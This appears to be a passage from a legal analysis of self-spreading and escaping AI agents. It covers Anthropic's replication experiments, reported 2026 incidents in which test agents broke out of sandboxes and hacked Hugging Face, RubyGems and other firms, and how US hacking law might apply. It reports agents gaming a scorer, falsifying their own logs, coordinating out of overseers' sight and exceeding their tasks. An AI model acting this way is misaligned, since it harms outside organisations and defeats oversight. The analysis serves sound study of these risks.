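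Anthropic tested actual spreading on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, rather than on the TV boxes. It put an agent on one of them, running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, instead of a small model. The agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 is far too big for such a device, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 was not copying itself, and that no other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle without its help. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete it.

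Anthropic warns that a worm running on thousands of household devices would have no central off switch. In its own demonstration, however, shutting down the server that ran GLM-5.2 would probably have stopped the spread, because the remaining small models could not reliably continue it on their own.

Anthropic expects that to change soon. It forecasts that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that worms carrying their own small models will follow shortly afterwards. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, which suggests how such worms might improve.

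Anthropic based its estimate of how far a worm could spread on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers called the estimate rough because it draws on one type of gadget and one past outbreak. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes them as conceding that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

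The forecast is at least easy to check. It would be much better supported if a model small enough to run on the target devices completed the whole cycle unaided, on devices with ordinary protection. Even if the forecast proves premature, it may matter in court, because a company that sells an unprotected TV box in 2027 will do so after a widely reported warning about what could run on it.

### An estimate of the damage

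Foreseeability may also depend on how large a loss people expected. Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tried to estimate this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They considered worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They argue that most criminals don't release such worms because it is hard to write an "elite exploit", an attack that works on more than ten million systems, needs no click from the victim and gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers.

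Their model sorts potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that its members could launch such a worm within a year by the probability that at least one would be willing. Call the result *p*. The chance of at least one attack in the year is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying P by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage, so a 20 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack counts as $2 billion. The formula simplifies by treating the five classes as independent, but attacks can share a source. In 2017 a single leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency supplied both WannaCry and NotPetya.

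Halstead and Righetti then supposed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit within three months. In their model, this adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. They also asked people to estimate the risk directly, whose answers implied a three- to fivefold increase.

Thirteen superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and eight cybersecurity experts took part in the summer of 2025, but only four experts answered the second round that winter. The researchers supplied the model's damage figures themselves and recruited participants who were easy to reach. The participants disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti say readers should treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides. The median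 expert forecast that AI would provide this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster forecast 2029, but Halstead and Righetti think these dates now look conservative.

The GovAI model leaves out worms that can change their own code after release. The worm that Guan and colleagues built worked through many ordinary weaknesses over several days and didn't need an elite exploit, which could open millions of machines very quickly. For both reasons, the GovAI figures can't be used to estimate the harm from an adaptive worm. They are better evidence about deliberate release, and about what the developer of a powerful AI model could foresee before publishing its weights. The median participant expected less damage if developers kept such models on their own servers with safeguards, though opinions varied greatly on how much less.

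### Objections to the experiments

Michael Bailey, a computer security researcher, objected that the exploit in Anthropic's device study was trivial and that the novelty is economic. He is right about the exploit, since Anthropic had left the simulated devices without password protection. The study therefore shows little about how well agents can break into systems. The danger could still be real, because many real devices are nearly as easy to enter. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners can't patch many of these devices and can only throw them away. In his view, the risk is old, and AI adds speed and scale.

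A human attacker will not spend an afternoon on a $55 TV box, but Anthropic expects lightweight agents to make that effort across a large share of household devices. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each further machine at zero. Liability under hacking statutes, however, does not normally depend on how much the attacker spent. If Bailey is right, agents will mostly produce more offences of a familiar kind, which would strain police and regulators without creating a gap in the law.

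The network that Guan and colleagues built was also unusually easy to move through, because every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine. The researchers accept that their results don't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-defended network, or survive there while defenders were watching. They reply that they set out to show that such a worm is possible, and they add that better models will make fewer coding errors. That is a fair answer for a court deciding whether someone should have foreseen the danger, but it is much less useful to a legislature that wants to know how likely an outbreak is.

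Researchers usually told the agents to spread, which also considerably weakens the experiments as evidence about a test escape, where the developer never asked its agent to leave the test network. It matters little for deliberate release, because the man releasing the agent gives the same instruction. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that people using AI to improve their hacking are a bigger threat at present than AI systems going rogue. He also cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's findings. The paper by Guan and colleagues was still under peer review when they released it.

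### Support for each fact pattern

The ratings below cover only laboratory evidence. The breaches of real organisations in 2026 are better evidence about the test escape than any of these experiments.

| Fact pattern | Closest experiments | Strength of support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Guan and colleagues; Air and colleagues | Strong that an agent can spread without step-by-step direction | A trial against active defences |
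| Test escape | Guan and colleagues, whose agent rewrote its own code to get round local controls | Weak to moderate, and indirect | An agent that leaves a sealed network without instructions to spread |
| Delegated task, with an outsider | Zhang and colleagues | Strong for assistants in their default configuration | Measurements outside a private test network |
| Delegated task, no outsider | Anthropic's test with three Claude agents | Limited | Spread to strangers' machines, and a measure of how often it happens |
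| Ownerless spread | Anthropic's device study; the separate GPU test by Guan and colleagues | Weak, because the tests cover only parts of the process | A small model that completes the whole cycle unaided and survives a takedown attempt |

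## What the 2026 incidents show, and what authorities did about them

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told these agents to spread, whereas researchers gave that instruction in most of the laboratory experiments. The incidents closely resemble the test escape, including the mistaken belief that the test network was sealed. The main difference is that, by the companies' own accounts, the agents did not install working copies of themselves on the machines they entered.

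### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In a technical report released in August, OpenAI says it ran the test in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without the filters that its commercial products use to block dangerous cyber activity. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, played a smaller part.

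The sandbox let agents fetch software through an internal package store called Artifactory. From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers leaked internal credentials when they processed it. Once the agents could run commands there, they gained administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used an account at a storage company, which OpenAI does not name, and broken into a customer's software at Modal, a cloud company.

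Hugging Face confirmed that five customer datasets were accessed but said that other models, applications and software packages were unaffected, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

OpenAI had told the agents to solve hacking exercises, not to attack Hugging Face, and in its summary of the incident it describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine how the attack developed. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises that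 were unintentionally impossible to solve, and were looking for a way to cheat.

Early coverage, such as Fortune's (2026), said the agents were trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They also found agents that joined the attack even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. This finding helps OpenAI show that it never authorised the attack. It also weakens the comparison between the agents and the contractor who sincerely believes that everything he can reach is part of the exercise.

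Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An alert about activity inside OpenAI's network followed on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

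### What OpenAI had already seen

Unlike the engineers in the hypothetical test escape, some people at OpenAI had reason to doubt their network. On 26 May agents reached the internet through another flaw in Artifactory, and around that time an internal team saw agents using a message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

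The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the compromised system offline, blocked the known weaknesses and let cyber tests resume on 7 July, one day before agents got out again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

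This chronology comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's report, and their investigation did not cover how the company handled the incident. The admissions are probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own carelessness. But they do not show what each manager knew, which could decide a case that depends on the company's knowledge.

The evidence about the agents is good but imperfect. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of its own record, so the log showed a different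 command from the one that ran. The falsifications they saw were small, but a court could not assume that a log is accurate just because a machine produced it.

### Three companies that Anthropic's models entered

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In each run, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

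Anthropic had left out the misuse filters and monitoring that it uses for its public models, though these models still had their safety training. They responded differently to signs that a target was real:

| Model | Route to a real organisation | What it obtained | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Credentials, and a database containing several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
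| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package | A security company's credentials, then access to more of its systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the fictional one | Access to one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

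Anthropic regards these incidents mainly as operational failures, since it had told the models something false. That reasonably describes the misconfiguration, but it fits Opus 4.7's behavior less well. Anthropic says that model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, yet its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not done the review, or had kept its findings quiet, investigators might have had no complaint to pursue. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking external systems during testing, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

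### Who attacked RubyGems?

RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May somebody began flooding it with malicious packages. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that there were more than 2,000 and that RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days. The packages ran the attackers' code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, and some tried to steal RubyGems users' credentials. RubyGems found no evidence that these attempts succeeded.

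Four months later, three researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. This is weak evidence on its own, because anyone could have used that label. The researchers also found that the agents fetched 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had taken over a German-language wiki, and used the same retrieval methods. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

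OpenAI then said its agents had reached the internet through RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". RubyGems said it could not tell whether AI agents had made or published the packages. So it is well established that OpenAI's agents used the platform, and likely that they were behind most of the campaign. But OpenAI did not admit the attempted theft of credentials in its statement. A prosecutor would probably need OpenAI's logs to prove who wrote a particular package.

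The RubyGems agents were apparently collecting public information, much of it from British local councils, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had begun with hacking exercises. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar episode three days before the RubyGems attack. An agent completing a spreadsheet could not open the files linked in it, so it tried to break through Artifactory to get them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The RubyGems and spreadsheet episodes are better evidence for the delegated task with no outsider than Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals, because nobody staged them. But they happened in training, so they don't show how often an agent working for a customer would do the same.

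### Other incidents and the count of 80

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, adds allegations about other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The complaint also refers to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, probably meaning the incident at a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An Australian prosecutor would care a great deal about which task the agents were doing and what they read, but the allegation alone establishes neither.

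KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have entered, which shows that the problem extends beyond two companies. Applying a statute would require more detail, including at least the date, the instructions and the system entered.

The most widely repeated figure in the case is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP, relaying NBC News, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The larger number counts losses of control, not hacked companies, since an agent can escape a developer's control without entering anyone else's computer. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases to the state and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

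### Many intrusions, very little propagation

The agents at Hugging Face put a small control script on the servers they entered. Every five seconds the script collected new commands from a public dataset, ran them and uploaded the results. This is an old technique for controlling hijacked machines remotely. The models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the script could not have devised a new attack once the agents stopped sending it commands.

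Mythos 5 came closer to releasing something that spread. Its fictional target instructed new employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public store for Python software. The model created and published a malicious package with that name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's automatic scanner. The hidden code sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to go further into the company's network.

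The package reached those 15 systems because they downloaded it. According to Anthropic, the package did not publish further packages or look for other machines, and Claude did not copy its own weights anywhere. A worm would have used the stolen credentials to spread from each victim's computer. Still, an agent that can publish a package could publish one that spreads this way.

More than 50 of OpenAI's own agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message and used it to pass on stolen credentials, attack methods and assignments. This partly resembles the text-based spread in the AgentWorm experiments, since agents took up the attack after reading what other agents had written. But OpenAI's agents had gone looking for help, and all of them were running on OpenAI's systems, so the attack could spread without a message having to copy itself into someone else's assistant.

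The agents also had little need to replicate, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of them. Even without replication, an attack could outlast the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and computer code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used both to regain administrator access.

OpenAI could still shut the models down, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. This distinguishes the incidents from the spread of agents that have no owner. But OpenAI did not shut the models down during the attack on Hugging Face, because it did not know the attack was happening. Activity fell after many of the test runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not explain why so many ended then.

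The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that an AI agent's escape from a test can lead to break-ins, but weak evidence that the agent will then replicate. None of them shows an agent spreading without an owner. A law that applied only to self-replicating AI would apparently not have covered any of the intrusions described here.

### The official response

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim doesn't want them to, but it is harder to build a case when the victim has publicly excused the suspect.

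The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation. The FBI director testified in September, and a Senate hearing followed on 30 September. Australia began its own inquiry. Such inquiries can produce evidence, but opening one does not establish that anyone broke the law.

California went further. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

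The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. In California, unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Public nuisance covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. In the state's view, anyone with an internet-connected computer bears part of the risk of OpenAI's tests.

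The suit is a civil case, not a prosecution for hacking, and neither claim requires the state to prove that an employee intended a break-in. Much of the case depends on whether the attack was foreseeable. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. The warnings in May, June and early July support at least the allegation about the test environment. The state has less support for its suggestion that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report describes an alert in its own network on 19 July, before the company had linked its agents to the breach.

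According to KPBS, OpenAI replied in a statement that California seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories had found. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a poor defence to nuisance. If every laboratory knew about the problem, it was also easier to foresee. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that the company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

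Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants together would owe up to $400,000, but it might count something else, such as misleading statements. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face. An order restricting tests could affect OpenAI much more than the penalties.

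California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the state is right, investigators lack access to evidence, and creating a new offence would not fix that. No court had ruled on any of these allegations when California filed its suit.

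At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, but those cases concern harm that its chatbot allegedly caused to users, not hacking by agents. A few days before California's suit, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. This Russian report relays the American outlet MediaPost, so it is weak evidence of what the organisations pleaded.

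### Reading the silence of prosecutors

The 2026 record gives some support to four possible explanations for the lack of prosecutions. Prosecutors may have no offence to charge, because one that requires knowledge may not fit engineers who thought the tests were contained. They may be unwilling to bring a case, since Hugging Face's chief executive has excused OpenAI, and they may not want to discourage disclosures like those OpenAI and Anthropic made about their incidents. They may see too little harm, since the harm described so far consists mainly of stolen credentials, copied data and days of disruption. Or they may still be investigating, since California was complaining as late as November that it lacked basic information.

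These explanations look alike from outside. The Love Bug case was more informative because the Philippine authorities gave their reasons for dropping the charges, and other lawyers could then dispute those reasons. A written decision not to charge OpenAI would be similarly useful if it identified which element of the offence was missing.

California's suit could produce better evidence sooner, depending on how it ends. A settlement would show little about the law, since companies often pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. If a judge dismissed the nuisance claim because the state had not shown enough harm, a claim over a worse incident might still succeed under the same law. A ruling that unsafe AI testing can never be a public nuisance would be much stronger evidence of a gap, though only in California's public nuisance law.

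## Testing the United States hacking statute

Federal prosecutors may have brought no charges over the 2026 break-ins because no offence fitted. They would probably turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which applies to companies as well as people and forbids breaking into almost any computer connected to the internet. But most of its offences require the defendant to have entered the computer intentionally, and engineers who believe their test network is sealed don't intend to enter anyone else's computers.

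### What the statute forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes "whoever" commits any of the acts it lists. It defines a person to include firms, corporations and any "legal or other entity", according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document service. Calling an AI agent an "other entity" would do little to help a prosecutor, since a court can't imprison software or collect a fine from it. The law also protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so the victim's location rarely matters.

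Section 1030(a)(2) contains the offence closest to ordinary hacking. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or going beyond the access they have, and obtaining information as a result. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any damage, so copying a company's private code is enough. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison. It rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

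Section 1030(a)(5) contains three further offences, which deal with damage:

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind about the damage | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intention | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
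| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | None, but the access must cause both damage and loss | 1 year |

The listed harms are losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to certain federal computers, and damage to ten or more computers in a year. An offender who intends damage under (a)(5)(A) and knowingly or recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life.

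"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Encrypting a hospital's files qualifies. Installing an agent that takes over the owner's graphics processor probably does too, because the owner can't use the processor. Reading a file without changing it does not.

Section (a)(5)(A) suits worms well because it covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program and intends it to cause damage, even if he doesn't enter the victim's computer himself. Under (a)(2), (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C), the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the access. None of the CFAA's offences punishes someone merely for being careless about where a program might go.

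### What Morris intended

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1988. He wanted to expose weak security on the early internet and designed the worm to go unnoticed. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the worm before installing itself. Administrators could have kept the worm out by faking a positive response, so Morris made it install itself one time in seven regardless of the response. He badly underestimated how often copies would run this check, and computers around the country slowed down or crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help much. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

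At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused at least $1,000 of loss by damaging information or preventing its use. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York rejected this reading, partly because an earlier version of the statute had repeated the mental-state requirement before the damage clause and Congress removed the repetition in 1986. The government therefore had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the harm.

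Morris also argued that he had accounts on some of the machines and had merely exceeded his permission. The court disagreed because he had used a mail program and a user-lookup program for purposes other than their intended function, and because the worm had guessed passwords to enter machines where he had no account. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), another appeals court read "intentionally" the same way. The defendant, a former bank employee, had used an old password to open the bank's files and said she never meant to damage them.

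Congress later divided the offence into intentional damage, reckless damage and damage without any required state of mind, and all three appear in Justia's *1997 US Code* (1997). The statute now makes explicit the distinction that the *Morris* court drew between intending access and intending harm. The 2007 text in Legal Information Institute's *18 USC 1030* required prosecutors to prove a loss of $5,000 or another listed harm for any damage conviction. Congress moved that requirement to the sentencing provisions in 2008, so a worm that slightly damages one computer can now be a minor offence.

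*Morris* is a strong precedent for the deliberate release. The man who tells his agent to break into every computer it can reach intends access just as Morris did. He chooses neither the targets nor the methods, but Morris didn't choose each target either. The test escape is different because the engineers wrongly believe their agent can't reach other people's machines. Morris misjudged how fast his worm would copy itself, but he always meant it to enter machines that belonged to others. If it had leaked from a laboratory computer that he believed was disconnected, the court's reasoning would not have supported his conviction.

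### When access is unauthorised

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court overturned his CFAA conviction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Court held that someone exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases. Using permitted information for a bad purpose is not enough. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier or could be a rule in a contract.

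This test is easy to apply to most break-ins by agents. An agent that uses stolen credentials or exploits a software flaw to reach private files has gone through a closed gate. An agent that reads public web pages usually has not. Ropes & Gray cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping publicly available data isn't access without authorization. OpenAI's agents would therefore probably not have committed an access offence by collecting public information from British councils.

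An owner can also withdraw permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company's access became unauthorised once Facebook told it to stop, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. A company that has suffered one break-in could send every AI developer a letter telling it to stay off its systems. The letter would help prove that any later access was unauthorised, but not that anyone intended it.

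The defendant probably also has to know that the access was unauthorised. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that doctors accused of illegally prescribing drugs knew they were acting without authorisation. The drug statute is worded differently, but the case shows that the Court is reluctant to punish people who sincerely believe they have permission. A knowledge requirement would help the security contractor who thinks everything he can reach is part of the exercise.

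### Who does the accessing

A prosecutor would first have to identify who accessed Hugging Face's servers, because no person typed the commands used to enter them. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, in a dispute about shopping, became the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to AI agents.

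Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from the store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.

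The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court started from *Van Buren*, which describes access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's systems, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The assistant did not count either, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The only remaining candidate was the user, whose browser made the requests. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers.

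The decision is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They ruled only on access under the CFAA and a similar California statute, on the evidence before them, and left tort claims open. The case had not gone to trial, so they were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win.

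In a test escape, the developer's own computers communicate with the victim's, with no customer in between. If the agent is a tool, the developer is its user, so the court's reasoning suggests that the developer accesses the victim's servers, although the court did not decide such a case. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that only the agent broke in. It does not help a prosecutor prove that the access was intentional, because if the agent is a tool, only the developer's intent counts.

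The ruling suggests that the shop owner in the delegated task may be the one who accesses other people's computers through her assistant, though she knows less about what is happening than anyone else involved. She should still be safe from conviction because she didn't intend that access. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, adds that a provider whose software does enough for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party.

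Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September.

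Amazon then filed a new version of its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the evidence supports the accusation, the August ruling may not fit the facts of the case. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the trial judge indicated at a November hearing that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. The judge later dismissed part of the suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

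### Is disabling safeguards enough?

Three lawyers at Ballard Spahr think the CFAA may already cover a test escape. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a developer may be liable under (a)(5)(B), the reckless damage offence, if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards and runs the model in an environment connected to outside networks. They also think the victims might be able to sue.

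In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. A jury could well find a developer reckless for giving a hacking task to a model without its usual filters and relying on one imperfect barrier. The argument is stronger now than when the lawyers published it on 3 August, because OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents had already reached the internet in May.

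But recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage, and the access that leads to it must still be intentional. The offence covers someone who breaks into a hospital's server to read a friend's records, realises that he might crash the system, and carries on until he does. The engineers in the test escape may have been reckless about whether their agent would enter a stranger's server at all, but (a)(5)(B) does not punish recklessness about access.

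Cohen and colleagues cite two cases showing that someone who intends to access a computer may be liable for damage they didn't intend. In *Morris*, the defendant meant his worm to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche meant its remote software update to reach the car, and the update allegedly caused damage that nobody intended. The court held that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent. Neither case shows that disabling safeguards amounts to intending access, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

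A prosecutor might prove intent in other ways. American courts have traditionally treated people as intending a result they know is practically certain, even if they don't want it, and the Supreme Court described intent this way in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). A developer that knew its agents broke into outside systems on nearly every run, and kept running them, would probably meet this standard. OpenAI's record falls short of it. Its staff blocked the known weaknesses before resuming tests in July, which suggests that they expected the agents to stay inside. An internal message predicting another escape, and accepting that the agents would attack somebody, would change this assessment.

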